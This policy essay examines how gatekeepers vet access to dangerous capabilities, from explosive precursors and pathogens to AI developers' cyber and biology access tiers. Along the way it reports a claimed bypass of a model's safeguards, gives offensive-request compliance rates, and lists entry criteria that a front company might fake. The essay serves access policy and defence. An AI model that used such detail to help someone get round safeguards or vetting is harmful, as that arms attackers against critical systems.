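European rules restrict the sale of some explosive precursors to the general public but exempt professional users, such as farmers. The exemption keeps the rules from stopping a great deal of ordinary work, but it also gives an attacker a reason to become a professional user, at least nominally.

The man who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway had a farm business, which made his purchases of bomb materials look legitimate. His case shows what an attacker will do to look like a professional, although it predates the current European rules and so is not a failure of the exemption. A seller who asked for proof of a business would have received it. Checking whether the order made sense for the farm's size and crops would have given the seller a better chance of noticing something, and a visit to the farm might have been better still.

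This matters for AI developers that approve companies. A security consultancy is even easier to set up than a farm, because it needs no land and its staff can work from anywhere. Registration papers and a website are weak evidence that it has real clients.

### Which checks are worth combining

The records check is cheap and keeps out a few people with serious convictions, so it is a reasonable minimum, but it is a poor defence against a first-time attacker. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks, passed the vetting that followed them, and a pill-mill doctor with a clean record would pass too.

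Checks on institutions add more if someone looks beyond the paperwork. An inspector can see whether a laboratory exists and whether its freezers are locked. People in an institution also usually have colleagues and managers, who are most likely to notice a change in them. This doesn't help if those colleagues and managers keep quiet, as they did at Fort Detrick, or if the institution is just one person with a registered business.

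Only checks on transactions respond to what a trusted person does. There is a strong case for including them in any gate whose users could harm others, but the DNA test showed that a check can be an industry practice and still stop very little. They are harder to apply to AI than to pathogens. An official can compare a shipment with a list of banned organisms, whereas a request to find a software flaw may look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

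The evidence therefore best supports combining checks that can each catch what the others miss. Two checks that rely on the same documents add little, because a front company with good papers will pass both. It is harder to get past a combination of a records search, a site visit and an independent review of transactions.

The evidence that vetting works is thin because the disasters are so rare. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no illness or death among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, but luck could account for that. If, without any vetting, someone with laboratory access would attack the public once every 20 years on average, about 37% of 20-year periods would still pass with no attack. An NSABB presentation noted that it is difficult to know what a personnel programme has prevented.

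A gatekeeper can get better data by testing the gate, as the researchers did with DNA orders. An AI developer could hire people to apply using shell companies, expired certificates or someone else's licence, and count how many are approved. It could also ask a few approved users to behave suspiciously, then record how long its staff take to notice.

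## Choosing who gets AI models with fewer cyber safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted who could use their strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI first asked users for a photo of their ID, while Anthropic first gave access to a short list of partners. By October both had access tiers with written entry rules, so outsiders can compare what the developers check with the traits they ought to look for.

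### From a partner list to written rules

OpenAI announced its pilot on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cyber security. Individuals could apply online. According to a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), they sent a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processed, and filled in another form if they wanted the best tools. In April OpenAI added a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

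Eight of the 17 companies that OpenAI named that month as early participants were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. Most of the others were large technology or security companies. OpenAI also committed $10 million in model credits to a grant programme, partly because many organisations cannot afford a round-the-clock security team.

Anthropic's first gate was much narrower. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the early partners did not have to pay the full cost.

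In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That criterion measures how much good a defender could do with the model. It is a sensible way to allocate scarce places among equally trustworthy organisations, but it is a poor guide to whether an organisation will keep its access safe. A company whose code runs in hospitals and power stations is also an attractive target for account thieves.

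Choosing partners one by one also doesn't scale. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It wanted to move quickly because it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release those models without safeguards. Meanwhile, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

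On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had loosened safeguards only on less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had introduced two tiers in August under the name Daybreak.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model that specialises in finding flaws and building exploits, on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went first to a small group of customers who already had access to the higher Daybreak tier. Google's similar Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

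### What OpenAI checks

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and checking patches | Penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development |
| Who may apply | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Organisations only, though some individuals may have access as exceptions |
| Identity check | Identity verification for individuals, a business check for organisations | A business check and stronger verification |
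| Other entry conditions | A paid plan and a hardware security key for individuals | Separate approval and single sign-on |
| What approval opens | Fewer refusals on several general models, but not on Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | Only with a further approval |

Persona carries out the business check for organisations. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then does its own checks of "eligibility and suitability". OpenAI's general guidance says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cyber security more widely. The guidance does not list the certificates or records that would satisfy these factors.

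One advantage of vague criteria is that an attacker can't use them as a checklist. But a refused applicant can't tell what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applies the same standard to a bank and a three-person consultancy.

OpenAI also states that a "commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access", whereas wealth alone is enough under the accredited-investor rule. Individuals still need a paid plan. Customers have to trust that OpenAI follows this policy, and the company has a commercial interest in admitting them. Shao describes cyber security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses.

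The decision about Red matters much more than the one about Blue. In August OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
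| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One request asked for a tool that would get past a Mac's password prompts and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. For the requests that look most like attacks, an attacker wrongly admitted to Blue got almost no extra help, at least with the models available in August. The test left out everyday defensive work, where Blue may make a bigger difference.

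OpenAI has a formal framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but the framework does not set a comparable standard for admitting users. OpenAI delayed Astra that month because it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber because it judged that model to be one level below. The Next Web objected that the framework "does not govern who gets the keys". This criticism is fair, because the safety of a model that completes 95% of such requests depends on who can use it.

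### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic publishes much more detail. All its tiers offer the same models, so a higher tier changes what the safeguards block. Some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are off limits in every tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
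| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plan | Any paid plan | Enterprise plan or paid API account | Enterprise plan or paid API account |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Identity, the work, and proof of professional standing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
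| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without needing new approval for current models. The tier therefore starts with organisations that Anthropic handpicked.

Red Team Access has the most detailed entry test. Some of the evidence relates to CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws that credits the people or firms who found them. What an applicant must show depends on what kind of organisation it is:

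- **A company's in-house red team** (staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them) must prove that the company has a security programme, name the team's lead and give its approximate size. It must confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show skill through certifications such as OSCP or CREST, public research or a redacted test report.
- **A testing firm** needs only one item in its own name: a recent CVE credit, the right to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), or an accreditation such as CREST or CHECK.
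- **A smaller testing firm with none of those** must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly and employ at least two certified testers. It also has to supply a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past 12 months.
- **A government red team** submits much the same as a company's team, but need not prove that its organisation has a security programme.

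Anthropic warns that matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval. It prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry to screenshots and LinkedIn profiles, which are easier to fake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which is fair to an honest applicant who forgot a document but also lets a dishonest one keep trying.

### Which trait each requirement could indicate

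The next table sorts both companies' requirements by the four traits a gate might test for. The last column gives a rough judgement of how much each requirement depends on having money.

| Requirement | Trait it could indicate | Depends on money? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID, or a business check | None directly, but a known user is easier to punish | Little |
| Paid plan | Ability to bear a loss, barely | Some, and more for an enterprise plan |
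| Description of the work and intended use | Good intent, on the applicant's word | No |
| Promise to test only with authorisation | Good intent, on the applicant's word | No |
| Controls on logins, devices and networks | Custody | Some |
| Background checks on staff | Good intent | Some |
| OSCP, GPEN or CREST certification | Competence | Some |
| Public research, conference talks or a test report | Competence | Little |
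| CVE credit | Competence, and some good intent | Little |
| Right to assign CVE numbers, or FIRST membership | Competence and some custody | Some |
| Accreditation of the whole firm | Competence and some custody | Yes |
| Cyber security section of an annual report | Some custody, and ability to bear a loss | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report | Custody | Yes |
| Paid bug-bounty programme at least 12 months old | Some custody, and ability to bear a loss | Yes |
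| Listing or security duty as an infrastructure operator | Custody, if a regulator checks | Some |
| Named team, lead and headcount | Custody | Little |
| Business registration at least a year old | Good intent, weakly, since impatient attackers won't wait | Little |
| Public service description, client reference or contract | Competence, and some good intent if the client is real | Little |
| Authority to test critical systems | Good intent, if the system's owner confirms it | Little |
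| Need for tasks that a lower tier blocks | None directly, but it limits how many people hold the access | No |
| Ability to strengthen cyber security more widely | Competence | Some |
| Review with the US government | Good intent, if officials know something the developer doesn't | Little |

Several of these are indirect wealth tests. An in-house team can prove its company's security programme with the cyber security section of an annual report, which is easiest for a publicly listed company. The other usual options are an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report, which require a paid outside audit, and a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. A charity with two highly skilled testers but none of this evidence would fail, unless it operates critical infrastructure under a security duty that Anthropic accepts instead.

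A SOC 2 Type II auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, which is better evidence than a bank balance that the company can keep its access secure. But a criminal group can pay an auditor with stolen funds, while many honest small organisations can't afford one. The requirement may therefore exclude a larger share of legitimate applicants than of well-funded attackers, which would push the likelihood ratio above 1.

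Anthropic softens the effect in two ways. A testing firm can qualify with one CVE credit, which takes skill and time but doesn't require an auditor. Anthropic's upper tiers are also open to organisations with a paid API account, so a small firm does not need an enterprise contract.

Few of the requirements concern the applicant's intent, and most of those that do rely on the applicant's own statements. Anyone can describe defensive work or promise to get permission before each test. Organisations only attest that they run background checks, so a front company would be vouching for its own staff. Investors can similarly vouch for their own wealth under Rule 506(b).

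A CVE credit is slightly better evidence of intent, because someone who reports a flaw gives up the chance to use it in secret. But an attacker could report a minor flaw and keep a serious one. AI models are also making credits easier to earn, so a credit may soon be weaker evidence of skill.

Anthropic's published reasons for refusing an organisation come closer to testing how the access will eventually be used. In October Anthropic said it considers whether an organisation's main business is defensive, whether someone could divert the capability, and whether anyone could compel the organisation to share it. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These questions are useful because they cover cases where a government forces an honest company to hand over its access. But they require judgement, and Anthropic does not say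 how it weighs them.

### Two applications under Anthropic's rules

A large retailer might have an enterprise plan, a SOC 2 Type II report and an in-house red team of six, none of whom holds an offensive security certification or has published research. The team might mostly run commercial scanning software and pass the results to the IT department.

The retailer has proof of a security programme, can name the team and its lead, and can confirm that a senior manager authorises each test. As evidence of skill, it can send a redacted internal test report, for which Anthropic's rules set no minimum quality. If it can also attest to the security controls, the retailer meets every listed condition for Red Team Access, though a careful reviewer might still refuse after reading the report. In the meantime, the retailer would have Defense Access. It has no realistic case for Specialized Access because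 it does not test power grids or interbank payment systems.

An independent researcher who holds the OSCP certification, speaks at conferences and has 12 CVE credits can apply as an individual, with a photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. The most they can get is Defense Access, which lets them analyse malware and confirm flaws but not develop exploits or attack tools. OpenAI would treat them similarly, because individuals can apply for Blue but not Red.

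The researcher could set up a company and apply again. The 12 existing credits may not help, because Anthropic wants a credit in the firm's name, but one new discovery credited to the firm could be enough. Without it, the firm would have to wait until it was a year old and hire a second certified tester. Either way, it would have to attest to organisation-controlled devices and background checks, which is odd for a one-person company.

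The researcher gets the weaker tool despite being the better tester, and the retailer's staff are more likely to break something by accident. Anthropic's preference for organisations makes more sense if it wants someone to oversee how the tool is used. The retailer probably has a security department and managers who might notice misuse, whereas nobody supervises the researcher. But the rule mainly rewards registering a company, since someone who registers one and is its only director is no more supervised than before.

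A better rule would require the researcher to have another source of supervision. For example, a software project that wants its code tested could name the researcher, approve the work and receive the results. The AI developer could then let the researcher develop exploits only for that project's code.

### Giving users the result instead of the model

Another way to serve people who fail the entry test is to give them the model's output without letting them instruct it. In August Anthropic began running Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens with direct access, because users can try to steer the model towards harm. A user who receives only suggested patches can't ask the same model for an exploit.

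This reduces the need to judge the user's character, so it avoids many of the entry tests' weaknesses. The tool still has to verify that the customer owns the code it scans, because a list of flaws in someone else's code is useful to an attacker.

Wealth affects access here too, because Anthropic launched the Mythos scans for customers on its enterprise plan. It also offered $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Security firms can apply to build Mythos into their own products or use it on behalf of clients, but each service needs separate approval.

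### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

In June the US government briefly took over part of the decision about who could use these models. Early that month President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic announced Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, for the public.

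At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order applied to people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

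Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. To obey such an order without cutting off every user, a developer has to know each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls for that. Ordinary identity checks may not establish nationality. For example, Anthropic accepts a driving licence as photo ID, and many countries issue licences to foreign residents.

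On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports roughly 20 such customers, none of whom OpenAI named. The restriction didn't last long, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, describes safeguards for a worldwide launch.

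The case for the restrictions was that a model so good at finding flaws could help hostile hackers attack critical networks before anyone fixed the flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic had in effect told Washington it had built a "cyber weapon". The concern about foreign states has some basis, since Anthropic (2026) later wrote that state-sponsored attackers had spent years gaining footholds in critical systems. A government may also know that a company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which a developer can't learn from a certificate.

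The order to Anthropic rested on something narrower, as far as the company could tell. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, supported it, telling reporters that almost nobody in the cyber security industry saw a factual basis for the action.

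Other critics objected to the process. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with no law or oversight behind it. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of approval should not become the long-term default. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

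Nationality is a crude test of intent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of would-be attackers and 60% of legitimate users are foreign nationals. Banning all foreigners would admit 30% of the attackers and 40% of the legitimate users, so an attacker would be 0.75 times as likely to get in as a legitimate user. The real result is likely to be worse than the true percentages would imply, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or steal an American's account. The ban also hit the wrong people. It locked out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, and some Glasswing partners are based abroad.

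An approved list can do better than a nationality rule if the officials who write it have good intelligence. It is also harder for an attacker to prepare for, because there are no published criteria to meet. But outsiders can't tell whether a decision was based on intelligence or on lobbying or politics. Specialized Access still has some of this problem because of the government's role, though a developer now also reviews each organisation and publishes at least a general description of who qualifies.

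### What the developers say the programmes achieved

Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more through October (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). More than 33,000 have been rated high or critical in severity so far. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

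OpenAI's clearest results come from research with its own models. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. SpecterOps, an outside security firm, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not completed after weeks of occasional effort.

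These numbers are good evidence that refusing a capable defender could leave serious flaws undiscovered. They are weaker evidence that the world is safer, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, and admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

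They also don't show whether the gates admitted the right people. A programme that admitted everyone would probably find even more flaws and admit more attackers. To judge the selection, outsiders would need to know how many people applied to each tier, how many the developer refused, how many it later removed and how many misused their access. None of these figures appears to be public. OpenAI's 95.0% and 2.0% measure how often a model answers approved users, not how often the company approves applicants.

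The developers may worry that detailed figures would show attackers the easiest way to get access, or that admitting to a case of misuse would alarm customers. The first concern is reasonable for figures broken down by type of evidence, but weak for simple totals. Even the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to anthrax, publishes how many applicants it refuses.

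## Choosing which researchers get restricted access

A security tester usually works for the owner of the system under test, who can confirm the job. Academic researchers rarely have a client who could vouch for them. They choose their own questions and often can't say in advance what they will find. A gatekeeper therefore tends to rely on a university post, a degree or a list of publications. These show that other scholars have taken the person seriously, but are weak evidence of what that person will do with a particular model.

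Some researchers also want access to look for faults in the developer's product, and their independence matters as much as their trustworthiness. A developer that picks its own critics may pick friendly ones, and a critic who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften their criticism. It may therefore be better for someone other than the developer to decide who gets access.

### How NTI matches the check to the tool

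Carter and Butchello wrote their January 2026 framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The framework covers AI tools trained on biological data. The developer first rates the tool's risk, then decides how much of the tool to hand over, and finally decides how thoroughly to check the user.

The rating depends mainly on how far someone could misuse the tool. Three features can raise the rating: new laboratory data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

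| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
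| 4 (high) | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

Offering a tool only through an API lowers the entry requirement by one step, because the host can watch how people use it and keep the safeguards in place. Someone who downloads the full model can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can't get those copies back. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello propose that the licence forbid further sharing.

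The checks on users build on one another:

- **An identifiable, legitimate user** has a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- **A user with a reason to need the tool** also passes a stronger identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and shows a link to the scientific community. Publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission can all serve. If a training module on preventing misuse exists, the user completes it.
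- **A user with a specific project** also supplies documents such as a grant award or evidence of institutional oversight. The gatekeeper can contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

That call to a colleague is probably the most valuable check on the list. An applicant can write a convincing project plan alone, but needs an accomplice to get past a colleague who should know about the work. The gatekeeper has to find the colleague's number independently, because an impostor could supply an accomplice's number instead.

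At the lower steps, an applicant who lacks the usual evidence can offer "a reasonable explanation" instead. This helps a scientist at a new institute with no website, but also an applicant who lies convincingly. Carter and Butchello accept that these decisions depend on good-faith judgement, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make them.

Companies that make synthetic DNA often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval for risky orders. Lighter checks on software are reasonable because a design still has to be turned into a physical organism. Carter and Butchello suggest that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

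Their framework is a proposal, so there are no results on whom it would admit. It would be expensive for a small academic group to run, so they recommend shared platforms that check users for many developers. Some people will be reluctant to use such a platform, whoever runs it. Scientists abroad may hesitate to register with a US national laboratory, and one interviewee said some researchers fear that identifying themselves could expose them to intimidation or funding cuts.

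General AI systems may also make restrictions on any single tool less effective. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns that these systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of restricted tools. They can also operate specialist tools for people who lack the expertise. If so, more of the responsibility for controlling access falls on the companies that run the general systems.

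### What OpenAI asks of biologists

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life-science research. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI launched it in April for approved enterprise customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

OpenAI checks the organisation first, whereas NTI starts with the person. OpenAI's *Request access* lists as criteria legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong governance, and secure control of who can use the model. An organisation must have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The person who submits the form goes through a government ID check.

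These conditions show whether applicants can safeguard their access better than a list of publications does, but a drug company with a compliance department can meet them far more easily than a group of four people can.

OpenAI has several biology programmes, and they ask for different things:

| Programme | What it opens | Who it is for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models for biological work | Organisations | Verified identity and affiliation, and a purpose that fits the institution's mission |
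| Rosalind Discovery | An older Rosalind model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring | Organisations, including academic laboratories | Organisational checks and a description of the research |
| Rosalind Research | The most capable Rosalind models | A more limited set of organisations | Additional review and approval |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Free API use for defensive projects | Universities, nonprofits, companies and other qualified teams | A project proposal, with answers on biosecurity and account security |

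OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that one laboratory's approval does not cover everyone with an email address at the same university. This limit is sensible because a university can have thousands of staff and the reviewer has assessed only a few of them. Approved organisations also can't offer the model to outsiders through their own products.

Laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan that has free seats and is led by the principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory. A Kenyan laboratory with an equally good research and safety record would instead need an enterprise or business agreement with OpenAI.

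The Biodefense programme is more open in this respect because qualified applicants anywhere can apply and OpenAI sponsors their use. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening for DNA orders, among the first participants. US government and allied partners with approved health or biodefence missions have a separate route.

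Of the four programmes, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* comes closest to NTI's test for its highest risk level. OpenAI asks applicants who will do the work, what they will do, where and when, and how others will get the results. A reviewer can compare this plan with the team's expertise. But the applicant writes every answer, and OpenAI does not commit to talking with someone else who knows the project, as NTI suggests.

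### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved researchers use its Mythos models with fewer biology safeguards. The programme seems to have opened to applications during the autumn. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by the life-science consultancy IntuitionLabs, described it as invite-only in September, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites researchers to apply. The latter mentions vetting but gives no criteria comparable to the detailed lists for security firms.

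Google's criteria are even vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) promises its latest systems to "trusted researchers" designing vaccines and other countermeasures, but doesn't explain how a researcher earns that trust. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that governments and biosecurity partners are also getting wider access. Applicants outside Google's existing network would find it hard to know how to begin applying.

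The number of researchers who need to apply depends on what the public model blocks. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it blocked biology requests very broadly so it could release the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company then rewrote the rules to allow more harmless work. According to IntuitionLabs, the August update cut the rate at which biology requests went to a weaker model by about 85%.

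Leaving routine biology questions unrestricted can reduce false refusals without judging anyone's credentials. A student asking about cell division no longer needs approval, and reviewers have more time for requests from virologists. This doesn't help people whose legitimate work is dual-use. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some of them.

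### Free use and deeper access

Many academic programmes lower the price of AI but leave its restrictions in place. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted seats in August 2026 to laboratories led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists on the plan still had to use Opus models, which were less capable than Fable, because Fable blocked professional biology and drug development.

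OpenAI's equivalent, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, relies even more on credentials. It requires a faculty or postdoctoral post at an eligible institution in a supported country, plus a relevant publication in the past three years. These rules are workable for giving out free subscriptions, where a mistake costs a little money, but they would be poor rules for a dangerous model because a past publication does not show what someone intends to do now.

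Evaluators, who test how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work, need a different kind of access. AISI ran its December cyber tests with the safeguards switched off, which a free academic seat would not allow. OpenAI also works with outside groups that test models before release. In biology, IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio an unredacted risk assessment and 110 pages of further material. In a SecureBio test, Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous requests.

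Restricted access lets outside researchers check claims that the public can't. But the developer usually decides which researchers to invite and what to show them, so even an honest evaluator could miss a problem in documents that the developer held back.

### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Testing a safeguard often means asking a model for something its rules forbid, so testers can lose their accounts or be threatened with legal action for doing useful work.

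Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith testers who follow its rules for reporting problems. A technical safe harbour would also protect their accounts from suspension. The company could let an independent body, such as a university, approve testers in advance, or give suspended testers a fair way to appeal.

A safe harbour would judge people largely by their conduct, so a careful tester without a university post could qualify. Advance registration, along with a requirement to report findings promptly and leave other people's data alone, makes it harder for an attacker to claim to be a tester once the company notices them. A safe harbour only makes it less risky for people to test models they can already reach, and doesn't give them access to restricted ones.

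Technology companies already make similar promises to people who report ordinary security flaws, but protection for research on a model's behaviour is less certain. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who think the company banned them for their work that it supports responsible safety research but that its usage policy still applies. So research credits from OpenAI do not come with the account protection that the 2024 proposal asked for.

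The terms for biology users go in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion and requires customers to cover its costs if a third party makes a claim over a use that broke the terms. Government bodies are exempt from covering these costs if their laws prevent them from agreeing to do so. These terms are understandable for a tool that could hurt people, but a small institute may be unable to afford such costs, so access would depend partly on wealth as well as academic credentials.

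### When a regulator chooses the researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, shows how restricted access can work when the company doesn't control who gets it. Under the law, a "vetted researcher" can obtain unpublished data from a very large platform to study risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can include some civil-society groups. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. They must also show that they can protect the data, explain why the project needs it, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Approval covers only that project.

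The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. A platform can't turn down a researcher because their last paper embarrassed it, but it can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

The law took effect for the largest platforms in 2023, but researchers couldn't apply for unpublished data until the end of October 2025. By then they were already having trouble with a simpler part of the law, which gives them access to public data without requiring a university affiliation. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X, partly for obstructing researchers.

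These disputes are good evidence that a legal right needs enforcement. They are much weaker evidence of how well the affiliation test selects people, because they concern a route that doesn't use that test. An AI version of the scheme would also need a regulator with enough technical staff to tell risky projects from routine ones, and a social-media dataset is a poor guide to making that distinction. The scheme's most useful feature for AI is that the company protects its systems while someone else decides whether the critic is legitimate.

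### What Cambridge Analytica says about affiliation

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, also ran a private company. In 2014 he used a personality-quiz app to collect Facebook data from the people who took the quiz and from their friends, most of whom had never heard of the app. His company broke Facebook's rules by passing data on tens of millions of people to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate.

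Facebook found out in 2015. It removed the app and demanded that everyone delete the data, but largely relied on their assurances that they had. The affair became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, when former employee Christopher Wylie and several newspapers described how the consultancy had used the data.

Facebook did not require academic credentials for the access Kogan used. At the time, it let ordinary app developers collect data about users' friends. Kogan's university post made the project look more like research, but a games company could have collected much of the same information, so the case does not show a credential check failing.

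The case is better evidence about oversight. Kogan did the work through a private company, so a Cambridge ethics committee had little chance to supervise it. The same could happen with AI access if a professor gets approval for university research and then uses the account for a consulting client. A gatekeeper that relies on the university's supervision has to confirm that the work is university research.

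The Facebook case also shows why NTI treats a downloadable model so differently from an API. Once the data had left Facebook, the company could ask for it to be deleted but could not make sure that it was.

### What an institution adds

Reviewers have good reasons to prefer applicants affiliated with an institution. A university may have an ethics board and a biosafety officer, colleagues may notice strange behaviour, and a scientist who misuses access could lose their career. The institution can also confirm that the applicant exists and still works there.

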